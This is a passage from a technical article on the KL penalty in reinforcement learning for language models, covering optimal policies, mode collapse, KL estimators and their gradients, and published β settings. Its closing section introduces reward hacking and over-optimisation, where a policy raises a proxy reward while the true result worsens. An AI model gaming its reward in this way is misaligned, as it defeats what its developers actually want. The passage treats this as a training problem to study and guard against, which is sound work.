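| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.55% | 6.57 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | almost 100% | 6.64 | 99.999% |

On the first prompt, a perfectly trained policy would fail 97% of the time at β = 1 but almost always succeed at β = 0.1. The change is abrupt because the multiplier grows exponentially as β falls. The optimal policy succeeds more than half the time when β is below 1/ln((1 − p)/p), which is 0.22 for the first prompt and 0.07 for the second.

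The KL divergence levels off at log₂(1/p), where p is the reference model's pass rate. For a pass rate of 1%, that is 6.64 bits. This is the divergence from the reference model to a policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model. Korbak and colleagues describe the equivalent target for a chatbot that must never swear, in which responses that contain a curse have zero probability and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

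At β = 0.001, the value in the R1-Zero run, the multiplier is about 10⁴³⁴. The penalty therefore puts no practical limit on the pass rate, and the optimal policy answers correctly on any prompt where the reference model has even a remote chance of doing so. If the trained policy still fails on a hard prompt, the likely reason is that it has never sampled a correct answer, which is the coverage problem.

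### Answers with equal rewards keep their proportions

For any two responses a and b, dividing one optimal probability by the other removes Z:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and β has no effect on the ratio. Suppose a problem has two valid solution methods, and the reference model uses one successfully in 30% of its responses and the other in 2%. The optimal policy then uses the common method successfully 15 times as often as the rare one, whatever the value of β. When almost all rollouts are correct, about 94% use the common method and 6% use the rare one.

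*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, under common settings, even perfect optimisation with unlimited computation would produce a policy dominated by one kind of answer. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy never makes a rare correct answer more likely than a common one. With graded rewards, a small β concentrates the optimal policy on the highest-scoring answers. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

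Between these cases, β determines how much extra reward a rare response needs to become more likely than a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a reference policy with two high-reward regions, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the rarer region becomes the more likely one under the optimal policy when β falls below 0.132. In the simulation, the switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

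Changing the direction of the penalty doesn't solve the problem. Developers sometimes choose forward KL because it has a reputation for covering every good answer. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum has a different shape:

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where Λ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. From a pass rate of 1%, this optimum has a pass rate of 10% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 0.1, compared with 2.7% and 99.55% under reverse KL. But two responses with the same reward still have the same denominator, so their ratio stays where the reference model put it.

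With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum is exactly as varied among correct answers as the reference model is, because it keeps their relative probabilities the same. It will look collapsed only if the reference model already gives one correct answer much higher probability than the others. "Designed to mode collapse" therefore overstates what the formula shows for these rewards.

The paper's experiment suggests that something else also reduces variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a required format, with a reward of 1 for either number. They tried several values of β and several random seeds, and all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred. The optimum would have kept both numbers in their original proportions, so these runs had moved away from it, and a run that settled on 2 had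 also reversed the base model's preference.

Two features of training can explain this. First, in a basic policy gradient with one logit per answer, equal advantages raise the more probable answer's logit faster, so the gap between two correct answers widens. Second, a weak penalty does little to correct that gap. In the example with two solution methods, a policy that is always correct but never uses the rare method has a divergence of about 0.065 nats from the optimum. At β = 0.001, this lowers the objective by 0.00006, a difference that sampling noise can easily hide.

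*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL term only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each rollout's reward by the probability of its outcome, so an answer that appears ten times as often gets a tenth as much credit each time. If the gradient computation treats the divisor as a constant, the policy moves towards giving each answer with probability proportional to its reward, and equally good answers become equally likely. The KL penalty then only has to keep the policy near the reference model.

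### Raising the reward of rare correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the rewards so that the optimum itself gives good answers equal probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for what counts as a good response. In each batch, it picks the good response z with the highest reference probability as an anchor. It then replaces the reward of every good response y with

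$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\,\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Other responses keep their original rewards. With the two solution methods above and β = 0.1, the common method still has a reward of 1, and the rare one now has a reward of 1 + 0.1 × ln 15 = 1.27. In the formula for the optimum, the extra 0.27 multiplies the rare method's weight by 15, which cancels the reference model's preference for the common one. This change to the rewards in effect removes the pull towards the reference model among good responses and leaves an entropy bonus that applies only to them.

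On the task of outputting 1 or 2, many models trained with MARA learned to give both numbers about equally often while still getting the format right. The results on less artificial tasks were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative chat requests using one reward model, then scored it on separate prompts using another. MARA scored 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of distinct answers was 4.1 with reverse KL and 4.6 with forward KL, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.25. Only the forward KL version's lead over GRPO clearly exceeds the noise.

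They also applied MARA to models that design drug molecules, where each evaluation takes substantial resources and duplicates are useless. Across two tasks and two quality thresholds, MARA produced 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm. Broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same.

These tests didn't include long mathematical solutions, where the method could cause problems. Two correct solutions of several thousand tokens can easily differ by 100 nats in log-probability, mostly because of wording. At β = 0.04, the rarer solution would get a bonus of 4, four times the reward for being correct.

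### Why the penalty adds no information about the target

A KL penalty appears to give each rollout a more detailed score. Many training programs apply it by subtracting β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the rollout's reward. For the midway toy policy at β = 0.1, the correct answer 408 gets a reward of 0.931, the wrong answer 398 gets 0.069 because it is less likely than under the reference policy, and the other two answers get 0. With long responses, almost every rollout would get a different reward, so counting the possible values would give a ceiling on the information per rollout far above one bit.

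The additional detail comes entirely from the response and the two models, so the earlier proof needs only a small change. Let y be the rollout, r the checker's 0/1 score and g the complete update, including the penalty. With a fixed baseline, and with h and R again standing for the training history and the unknown reward function,

$$I(g;R\mid h)\ \le\ I\big((y,r);R\mid h\big)\ =\ I(r;R\mid y,h)\ \le\ H(r\mid y,h)\ \le\ 1\text{ bit}$$

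Only the first step changes. The program now computes g from the rollout, the score, the current policy and the reference model, but h fixes both models. Once the rollout is known, so is the penalty, and only r remains uncertain. For example, the answer 398 could have earned either 0.069 or 1.069, depending on the checker's result. The ceiling for a group of eight is still 8 bits.

The proof also covers programs that add the penalty to the loss separately. It still holds when a program resets the reference model to a recent copy of the policy, as R1-Zero's did, because that copy is part of the history. It would fail if the reference model had information the learner lacks, such as if it had been given the answers.

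The penalty can move the policy even when the scores contribute nothing. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, the advantages computed from the checker's scores are zero, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference model. Someone who already has the training history can't learn anything from that update about which answers are correct.

### The indirect effect on later rollouts

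The penalty affects how much the run learns later because it changes what the policy samples next. For prompts with a starting pass rate of 1%, like the one in the earlier table, a score carries at most 0.08 bits of information. At the optimum for β = 1, the pass rate is 2.7% and the maximum rises to 0.18 bits. At the optimum for β = 0.2, the pass rate is 60% and the maximum is 0.97 bits. At the optimum for β = 0.1, the policy nearly always succeeds, so the maximum falls to 0.04 bits.

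An intermediate penalty can therefore keep scores informative, but only by preventing the policy from succeeding reliably. Keeping scores informative is thus a poor reason to choose it for prompts the policy could otherwise solve. On prompts the policy rarely solves, a strong penalty makes scores less informative because it keeps the pass rate low and delays successes.

The penalty can also stop alternatives from disappearing. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy never gives a response less than e^(−1/β) times its reference probability. At β = 1, every response keeps at least 37% of its original probability, so the policy continues to try it. At β = 0.04, the minimum falls to one part in 72 billion of the original probability, which is too small to keep a response being sampled in a run with a few million rollouts.

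### Distance from the reference and information received

The distance a policy has moved from its reference and the information it has received about the target are easy to confuse because both are measured in bits. In one special case, they are equal on average. Suppose an observer thinks each of the four toy answers is as likely to be correct as the starting policy is to give it. A policy that learns to give only the correct answer moves 1 bit if that answer is 398, 2 bits if it is 408, and 3 bits if it is either of the others. The average, weighted by the observer's probabilities, is 1.75 bits, which is also the observer's initial uncertainty.

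The agreement disappears when what the policy learns applies to many prompts. Suppose the reference model boxes its final answer in one of every 16 responses to each prompt, and the checker accepts only boxed answers. A policy that always uses the box has a KL divergence from the reference model of at least 4 bits on every prompt, or at least 40,000 bits summed over 10,000 prompts. An observer who started with 16 equally plausible formats would need only 4 bits in total to identify the right one.

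Training can also change a policy when the rewards carry no information, as the experiments with coin-toss rewards showed. And when every rollout in a group gives the same wrong answer, the rewards are informative but don't change the policy.

The coefficient β limits only how far the optimal policy can be from the reference model. The optimum must score at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective, so with rewards between 0 and 1, its KL divergence from the reference can't exceed 1/β nats. At β = 0.001, that limit is 1,000 nats, or 1,443 bits, on a single prompt. If that prompt has one correct answer, the scores from a group of 16 rollouts supply at most 4.1 bits. The KL divergence during training is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has learned about the target.

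### Why theory finds faster learning

Some theoretical results seem to contradict the proof above, because they show that a penalised learner needs fewer scores. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that sees a prompt, gives a response and receives a noisy score. Without a penalty, getting within ε of the best possible average reward takes on the order of 1/ε² scores in the worst case. With a penalty, getting within ε of the penalised optimum takes about 1/(βε) scores, if ε is small and the reference model covers the possible responses well enough.

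The saving comes from the shape of the penalised objective. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, but the learner overestimates one reward by 0.1. At β = 1, the best policy for those estimates chooses that response 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, and the penalised objective falls by 0.00125. If the error is 0.05, the loss is about 0.0003. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter because the penalty makes the policy respond gradually to small differences in reward. Without a penalty, the learner picks whichever response looks better. If the other is actually better by 0.1, the learner loses 0.1, so the loss is proportional to the error. With n scores, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n with the penalty and 1/√n without it.

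Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do better than the smaller of the two rates. The saving therefore disappears when β is no larger than ε. The table shows both rates for ε = 0.001, leaving out constants and a factor for the number of candidate reward functions. For the earlier prompt with a 1% pass rate, the last column shows how far the untrained reference model's score is below the best possible score on the penalised objective.

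| β | Scores needed, order of magnitude | Shortfall of the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 25,000 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 0.99 |
| No penalty | 1 million | 0.99 |

A stronger penalty moves the optimum closer to the starting model but gives the model no more information about which answers are correct. At β = 1, the untrained model is already within 0.007 of the optimum, although it fails 99% of the time. Raising β also lowers e^(R_max/β), the most by which the optimum can multiply any response's probability.

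The algorithm behind this result also needs many scored responses to get started when β is small. It first scores responses from the reference model, fits an estimate of the reward, and builds an intermediate policy from that estimate. It then scores responses from the intermediate policy and fits the estimate again. The number of scores in the first stage grows with 1/β², so at β = 0.001 it is at least in the millions.

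Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, later removed the requirement for good coverage by using an algorithm that favours responses whose rewards are still uncertain. Its regret, the total shortfall from the penalised optimum over T rounds, grows with the logarithm of T, whereas in standard results without a penalty, regret grows with the square root of T.

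Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, found that a learner doesn't need the bonus for uncertainty. In each round, their algorithm compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference model, then fits a preference model and adopts the optimal policy for that model. This works because every candidate optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference model might give, so the learner keeps trying all of them. However, the bound on regret contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is 72 billion at β = 0.04, so the guarantee is useful only with a strong penalty.

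*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has K possible actions and cannot generalise between them. Its regret is logarithmic in the number of rounds, T, only if there are at least about 1/β² rounds per action, which is 625 at β = 0.04 and a million at β = 0.001. With fewer rounds, regret grows with √(KT), as it does without a penalty. If every possible response counts as an action, a language model would never get enough rounds per action to reach logarithmic regret.

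Ji and colleagues caution that an algorithm with low penalised regret may do poorly on plain reward, and report that results measured on plain reward remain at 1/ε². Weakening the penalty doesn't avoid this. If the reference model gives the best responses a total probability of p, the penalised optimum can fall short of the highest possible reward by up to β ln(1/p). To guarantee a shortfall below ε, β must be less than ε/ln(1/p). The faster rate then becomes ln(1/p)/ε², which for p = 0.01 is 4.6 times the ordinary 1/ε². With right-or-wrong rewards, the shortfall is usually far below that limit, as the 99.55% pass rate at β = 0.1 showed. But when good and bad responses differ so clearly, a learner can also tell them apart quickly without a penalty.

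Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggest that their theory helps explain why language models improve after so little reinforcement learning, and cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The settings of the R1-Zero run don't support this, because at β = 0.001 the penalty would reduce the number of scores needed only for a learner trying to get within less than 0.001 of the optimum. A more plausible explanation is that the base model already gave correct answers a reasonable probability.

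## Computing and setting the KL penalty

The KL penalty compares two distributions over whole responses. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹⁷⁶ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so a program cannot calculate the divergence exactly and has to estimate it from the rollouts it has already sampled. Some common estimation methods leave the policy with no penalty, or with a different penalty from the one in the objective.

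### Three estimators

For a sampled token, let x be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Training programs mostly use one of three estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post:

$$k_1=-\log x,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log x)^2,\qquad k_3=x-1-\log x$$

The estimate for a whole response is the sum over its tokens.

Suppose the policy begins a sentence with "So" 20% of the time and "Then" 80% of the time, while the reference model uses them 10% and 90% of the time. For "So", x is 0.5. The exact divergence at this position is 0.044 nats.

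| Estimator | If the policy samples "So" | If it samples "Then" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.118 | 0.044 | 0.324 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.007 | 0.054 | 0.093 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.074 |

k1 is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative for most samples here, although a divergence never is. k3 adds x − 1 to k1. The addition averages zero over the policy's samples and cancels much of the noise. k2 is slightly wrong on average. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes another remedy, from the AlpacaFarm training code, which replaces negative values with zero. In this example, that would raise k1's average to 0.139, three times the true divergence.

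### A good estimate can have the wrong gradient

By these figures, k3 is the best choice for logging the divergence. Training, however, requires the gradient of the divergence. Changing the policy's weights alters both the log-ratio for each token and how often the policy samples that token. Automatic differentiation of an estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, because it treats the sampled tokens as fixed.

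The gradients for one sampled token y are

$$\nabla k_1=\nabla\log\pi(y),\qquad \nabla k_2=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y),\qquad \nabla k_3=(1-x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Over the policy's own samples, the first averages to zero, for the same reason that a constant baseline doesn't change the expected update. The second averages to the gradient of reverse KL, which is the penalty in the objective, and the third to the gradient of forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025) derive all three results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, though they use "reverse" for the divergence that most papers call forward.

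The alternative is to treat the estimate as a fixed number and subtract it, times β, from the rollout's reward. The policy gradient then handles the change in sampling frequencies. In the example, with one logit for "So", the two placements give these average gradients:

| Estimator | Differentiated in the loss | Subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 (no penalty) | 0.130 (reverse KL) |
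| k2 | 0.130 (reverse KL) | 0.037 (neither divergence) |
| k3 | 0.100 (forward KL) | 0.030 (reverse KL minus forward KL) |

A positive number means the penalty lowers the probability of "So", bringing it closer to the reference model's 10%. An estimator that is right in one place can therefore be useless in the other.

GRPO differentiates k3 in the loss. Tang and Munos regard this as a bug, because the whole penalty comes from the term x − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the penalty, even though the estimated divergence would still be correct on average. GRPO's penalty acts as a forward KL, which does pull the policy towards the reference model, but with a reward it leads to a different optimum than reverse KL, as the previous section showed.

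Subtracting k3 from the reward is worse, because it can push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the policy's probability for "So" has fallen to 1% while the reference model gives it 20%. When the policy does sample "So", k1 is −3.0, so subtracting it increases the reward and pushes the token's probability back up. k3 is 16.0, so subtracting it reduces the reward and pushes the probability down further. At β = 0.05 the deduction is 0.8, almost as large as the reward for a correct answer.

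Subtracting k1 from the reward has the same drawback under GRPO as a bonus for rare answers. If all eight rollouts are wrong, their rewards differ only in the penalties, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these into full-sized advantages, however small β is. The program should drop the division or apply it only to the checker's scores.

### Later tokens and old rollouts

A loss that penalises each token separately also misses part of the divergence. Suppose the policy and the reference model both choose methods A and B half the time each. After A, the policy's remaining tokens diverge from the reference by 5 nats in total, and after B they don't diverge at all. The divergence over whole responses is 2.5 nats, and choosing A less often would reduce it. But a per-token loss doesn't discourage the policy from choosing A, because the two models agree at the token where the choice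 occurs. Subtracting the whole response's k1 from its reward does discourage that choice. Tang and Munos reduce the noise in this version by crediting each token only with the log-ratios from its own position onwards, since it can't affect earlier ones.

A further error appears when a program makes several updates from one batch, because the rollouts then come from an older policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO reweights the reward term for this but not the KL term. Their correction multiplies k3 by w, the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, adopts the same correction. The gradient becomes

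$$\nabla(w\,k_3)=w\,(k_3+1-x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=w\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

The x terms cancel and leave the reverse-KL gradient for that token. This works even on fresh rollouts, where w equals 1, because w still has a gradient. The correction also removes a source of instability. For the "So" that has fallen to 1%, plain k3 multiplies the gradient by −19, while the corrected version multiplies it by −3.0. If the policy's probability were one in 10,000, the multipliers would be −1,999 and −7.6. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, plain k3's very large weights make updates noisy, and the damage accumulates over a run.

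The correction still ignores how a token affects later ones. Reweighting whole responses would account for this, but each response's weight would be the product of its per-token ratios. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000, so a few responses would dominate the update.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes an estimator called k3+, which has k3's value and k2's gradient. The policy trains exactly as it would with k2 in the loss, but the logged KL value is k3's, which is less noisy.

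### What happened in training runs

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a policy with 100 possible answers, where they could calculate the exact gradient. They started the policy away from the reference and applied only the penalty. Differentiating k1 let the divergence grow, because the updates were pure noise. Differentiating k3 reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, differentiating k3 led the policy to the forward-KL optimum.

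The difference was much smaller on a language model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001, and k3 in the loss gave about the same reward as the correct gradient at any given divergence. They suggest this is because forward and reverse KL nearly agree when the policy is still close to the reference. They also tested a case where the policy is far from the reference, training the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising reverse KL alone. k3 made little progress, a correct per-token gradient did better, and a gradient for whole responses was faster still.

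In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared k1 and k3 in each of the two placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with fresh rollouts, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Penalty | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 subtracted from the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable; stable runs resembled runs without a penalty |
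| k3 subtracted from the reward | Reverse minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable, with lower scores than k1 in the reward |

At β = 0.05, subtracting k1 from the reward gave higher mathematics scores than using k3 in the loss, with an average relative improvement of 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama. On college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not in the training data, the improvement was 19% for Qwen and 4% for Llama. For both methods, scores fell as β rose.

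These results seem to conflict with Tang and Munos's finding of little difference, but Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal divergence, while Shah and colleagues compared scores at equal β. The same β can restrict the policy more in one setup than in the other, and weaker penalties scored higher in these runs, so some of k1's lead may come from a looser constraint. Forward KL from the reference stayed lower with k3 in the loss, which fits this explanation, but k3 also directly minimises that quantity. Shah and colleagues say their measurements don't explain the gap.

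A further test does support using the correct gradient. Subtracting an estimate of the divergence from the reward and also differentiating it in the loss captures both ways the divergence depends on the policy, so the gradient is correct for both k1 and k3. At β = 0.1, both versions beat k3 in the loss alone on every evaluation. Using k3 in both places gave the best scores on the science questions, so the poor results with k3 in the loss alone come from its placement.

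*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) gives a stronger reason to avoid k3 in models that estimate one likelihood for a whole response instead of one per token. If the log-likelihoods under the reference and the policy differ by 20, k3 can reach 485 million, while k2 is 200. Training with k2 was stable in a comparison on Sudoku puzzles, and the paper adopted it.

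For a new run with fresh rollouts, subtracting k1 from the reward is the safest of these options. Both of Shah and colleagues' setups used algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation, so their results don't cover subtracting k1 from the reward in algorithms that do.

### The case for dropping the penalty

Reported values of β are hard to compare because they depend on the estimator and on how the program scales rewards. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which enlarges the reward's part of the update but not a KL penalty in the loss. With groups of eight, it enlarges the reward's part by an average of about 1.9 times for a prompt with a 50% pass rate and 2.6 times for one with a 1% pass rate. A nominal β of 0.04 therefore acts like 0.022 on the first prompt and 0.015 on the second.

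Many developers of reasoning models remove the KL penalty by setting β to zero. One argument for this is that an accurate checker makes the penalty unnecessary. Removing it also saves memory and computation. A reference copy of a 31-billion-parameter model takes up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and the program has to run every rollout through it. *DAPO* also argued that a reasoning model should be allowed to move far from its starting point.

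For mathematics and code, most of the evidence on accuracy favours a weak KL penalty or none. In Shah and colleagues' experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did best with no penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics.

With LoRA, the penalty takes less memory, because the frozen weights serve as the reference model and the program doesn't need a second copy. LoRA may also make the penalty less necessary. In a workshop paper, *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps. They tried six LoRA ranks from 4 to 128 for each model, both with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it. The table shows how average accuracy across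 the ranks changed, in percentage points, when they removed the penalty.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −0.04 | −0.10 | +2.19 |
| Gemma-3-1B-it | +1.49 | −0.07 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.20 | −0.17 | +0.84 |

Any of these changes could be noise, since each setting had one random seed and the GPQA scores vary by several points from rank to rank. The paper reports that removing the penalty cut training time by 7% to 20%, but the running times in its tables imply average savings of 5% to 11%.

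Divergence from the reference model grew with LoRA rank, and rank-16 LoRA stayed about ten times closer to the reference than full fine-tuning did, with or without a KL penalty. Rottman and colleagues prove an upper limit on the divergence that rises with rank, but only for a single-layer network near its starting point. They offer the proof as intuition, and the measurements are better evidence.

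### The case for keeping it

In the same study, full fine-tuning of the Gemma model ended with a reward of zero without a penalty and 3.0 with one. LoRA ended just below 4.0 with or without it. Dropping the penalty without checking is therefore risky, but this result doesn't show that full fine-tuning needs one. The study kept its hyperparameters fixed, so the learning rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning. *DAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter model successfully without a penalty.

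The evidence for a penalty is stronger when rollouts are out of date. Large systems often generate rollouts while updating the policy, so a rollout may come from a policy that is many updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Training became unstable without a penalty. With β = 0.005, it remained stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although neither gives exactly the right gradient for old rollouts. Here too, training was unstable with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward.

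*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a more targeted remedy for stale data that leaves the policy free to move away from the reference. The training program ignores wrong rollouts whose probability per token is much lower under the current policy than under the policy that generated them. It keeps correct rollouts however old they are.

The penalty may also be worth keeping to slow an early loss of variety in the model's outputs, or when the reward is unreliable, which the next section covers.

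### A penalty that fades during training

*RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues at JPMorganChase, August 2026) tested that last use by training Google's Gemma 4 models to turn questions into database queries. The policy can run draft queries, inspect columns and search for stored values over up to eight turns before it answers. Training used 6,601 questions from BIRD-SQL, a public benchmark, with 16 rollouts per question and *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling and looser upper clipping limit. The reward combined seven parts, the largest of which checked whether the query returned the right rows.

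They compared two runs of the smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B. One had no KL penalty. The other had β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, β = 0.001 for the next 40, and no penalty after that.

| | No penalty | Fading penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | From 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps | From 0.40 to 0.20, more slowly |
| Accuracy during training | Stalled once entropy had collapsed | Still rising after step 100 |
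| Accuracy with one answer | – | 2.09 points higher |
| Accuracy with a vote among 16 answers | – | 1.96 points higher |

With the schedule, the E4B model's single-answer accuracy rose from 65.12% to 68.45%. The 2.09-point lead is most of that gain and corresponds to about 32 of the 1,534 test questions. The difference is useful, but some of it could be chance because there was only one run of each kind.

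A β of 0.005 is far too weak to limit where the policy ends up, and the objective contained no penalty from step 80 onward, so the schedule must have worked by changing how the policy got there. If a token has become seven times as likely as under the reference model, the reverse-KL penalty pushes its probability down with a weight of only about 0.01, compared with advantages of around 1. But the penalty always pushes in the same direction, whereas the rewards push most tokens up in some rollouts and down in others. Over dozens of steps, this small, steady push probably slowed the policy's narrowing.

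Kakkar and colleagues didn't compare the schedule with a constant β or with the entropy controls described earlier, such as Clip-Cov or REPO, so the experiment doesn't show that a KL penalty is the best way to do this.

They also used the schedule on the 31-billion-parameter model, but did not do a matching run without the penalty. The model's entropy started at only 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08. Usually, only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups in a step had any difference in reward. Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy from 71.19% to 73.66%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts barely changed, from 76.9% to 77.2%. Supervised training on worked solutions raised that share to 81.29%, and reinforcement learning afterwards brought single-attempt accuracy to 74.32%. The schedule preserved variety for longer, but it was training on worked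 solutions that widened the range of questions the model could solve.

### Resetting the reference model

Another option is to keep β constant and periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, as R1-Zero and ProRL did. Zhang and colleagues build these updates into their method so that the policy can move far from the initial checkpoint. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference model closed the gap between penalised and unpenalised runs.

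The formula for the optimum shows what resets do. If the policy reaches the optimum before each reset, every stage multiplies a response's probability by e^(R/β) before rescaling. After n stages, the result is

$$\pi_n(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{nR(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a single stage with a coefficient of β/n. With β = 1 and a prompt the original model solves 1% of the time, the optimal pass rate is 2.7% for the first stage, 60% for the fifth and 99.55% for the tenth. A single stage with β = 0.1 also has an optimal pass rate of 99.55%. R1-Zero's run contained 26 periods of 400 steps, so its β of 0.001 would correspond to about 0.00004 over the whole run if each period had reached its optimum.

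Resets therefore limit how far the policy moves in each stage, but not how far it moves in total. They also can't restore variety that the policy has already lost. If its answers have collapsed to a single method before a reset, the new reference model favours that method too, and the penalty then helps to preserve it. A developer should check the variety of rollouts before each reset and, if it has collapsed, go back to an earlier checkpoint.

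### Forgetting other skills

Developers also use the penalty to stop a model from losing abilities that the training doesn't exercise. The penalty protects these abilities only indirectly, because it measures divergence on the training prompts. In a run on mathematics problems, it penalises changes in how the model answers those problems. Because all prompts share the same weights, the run could also change the model's answers to legal questions a great deal, without adding to the penalty.

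The available comparisons don't show that a stronger penalty protects performance on subjects left out of training. In Shah and colleagues' runs, raising β lowered scores on the science questions as well as on mathematics. If forgetting had been the main problem, a stronger penalty should have raised the science scores. Rottman and colleagues trained on school mathematics and found no consistent loss on GPQA science questions when they removed the penalty. Both studies used short runs, and multiple-choice science questions are close to the training task, so the results are little evidence of whether a long run would damage a model's writing, its command of other languages or its refusal of harmful requests.

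*DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences in one stage, because training on them one after another often makes a model forget the earlier ones. Mixing in prompts for the skills worth keeping lets the reward maintain those skills directly, and any KL penalty also applies to them. A developer who can't score such prompts can still include them with the KL penalty alone. In either case, the developer should test those skills separately during the run.

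### Published settings

The table lists settings from 2024 to August 2026.

| Date | System or study | Form of the penalty | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *DeepSeekMath* | k3 in the loss | 0.04 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | k3 in the loss, new reference every 400 steps | 0.001 |
| 2025 | *DAPO* | None | 0 |
| December 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | k3 in the loss, reweighted for old rollouts | Depends on the domain; weak or zero for mathematics |
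| June 2026 | Rottman and colleagues, LoRA on small models | k3 in the loss, compared with none | 0.05 or 0 |
| August 2026 | Kakkar and colleagues, database queries | In the loss, with the initial policy as reference | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 |

Software defaults can determine which KL estimator a run uses and where it is applied. Rottman and colleagues used k3 in the loss because it is the default in TRL, a widely used training library. Shah and colleagues reported that, by December 2025, another library, Prime-RL, seemed to have removed its KL loss, while VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL let users subtract k1 from the reward by changing the settings. A run's description should therefore give the estimator, its placement and the reset schedule along with β.

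## The KL penalty when the reward is wrong

Developers also use the KL penalty to guard against reward hacking, because the reward in most runs is only a proxy for what they want. Increasing the proxy usually improves the true result at first, but past some point the true result gets worse while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Developers hope that a policy held close to its reference model will never reach that point.

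### Measuring the rise and fall

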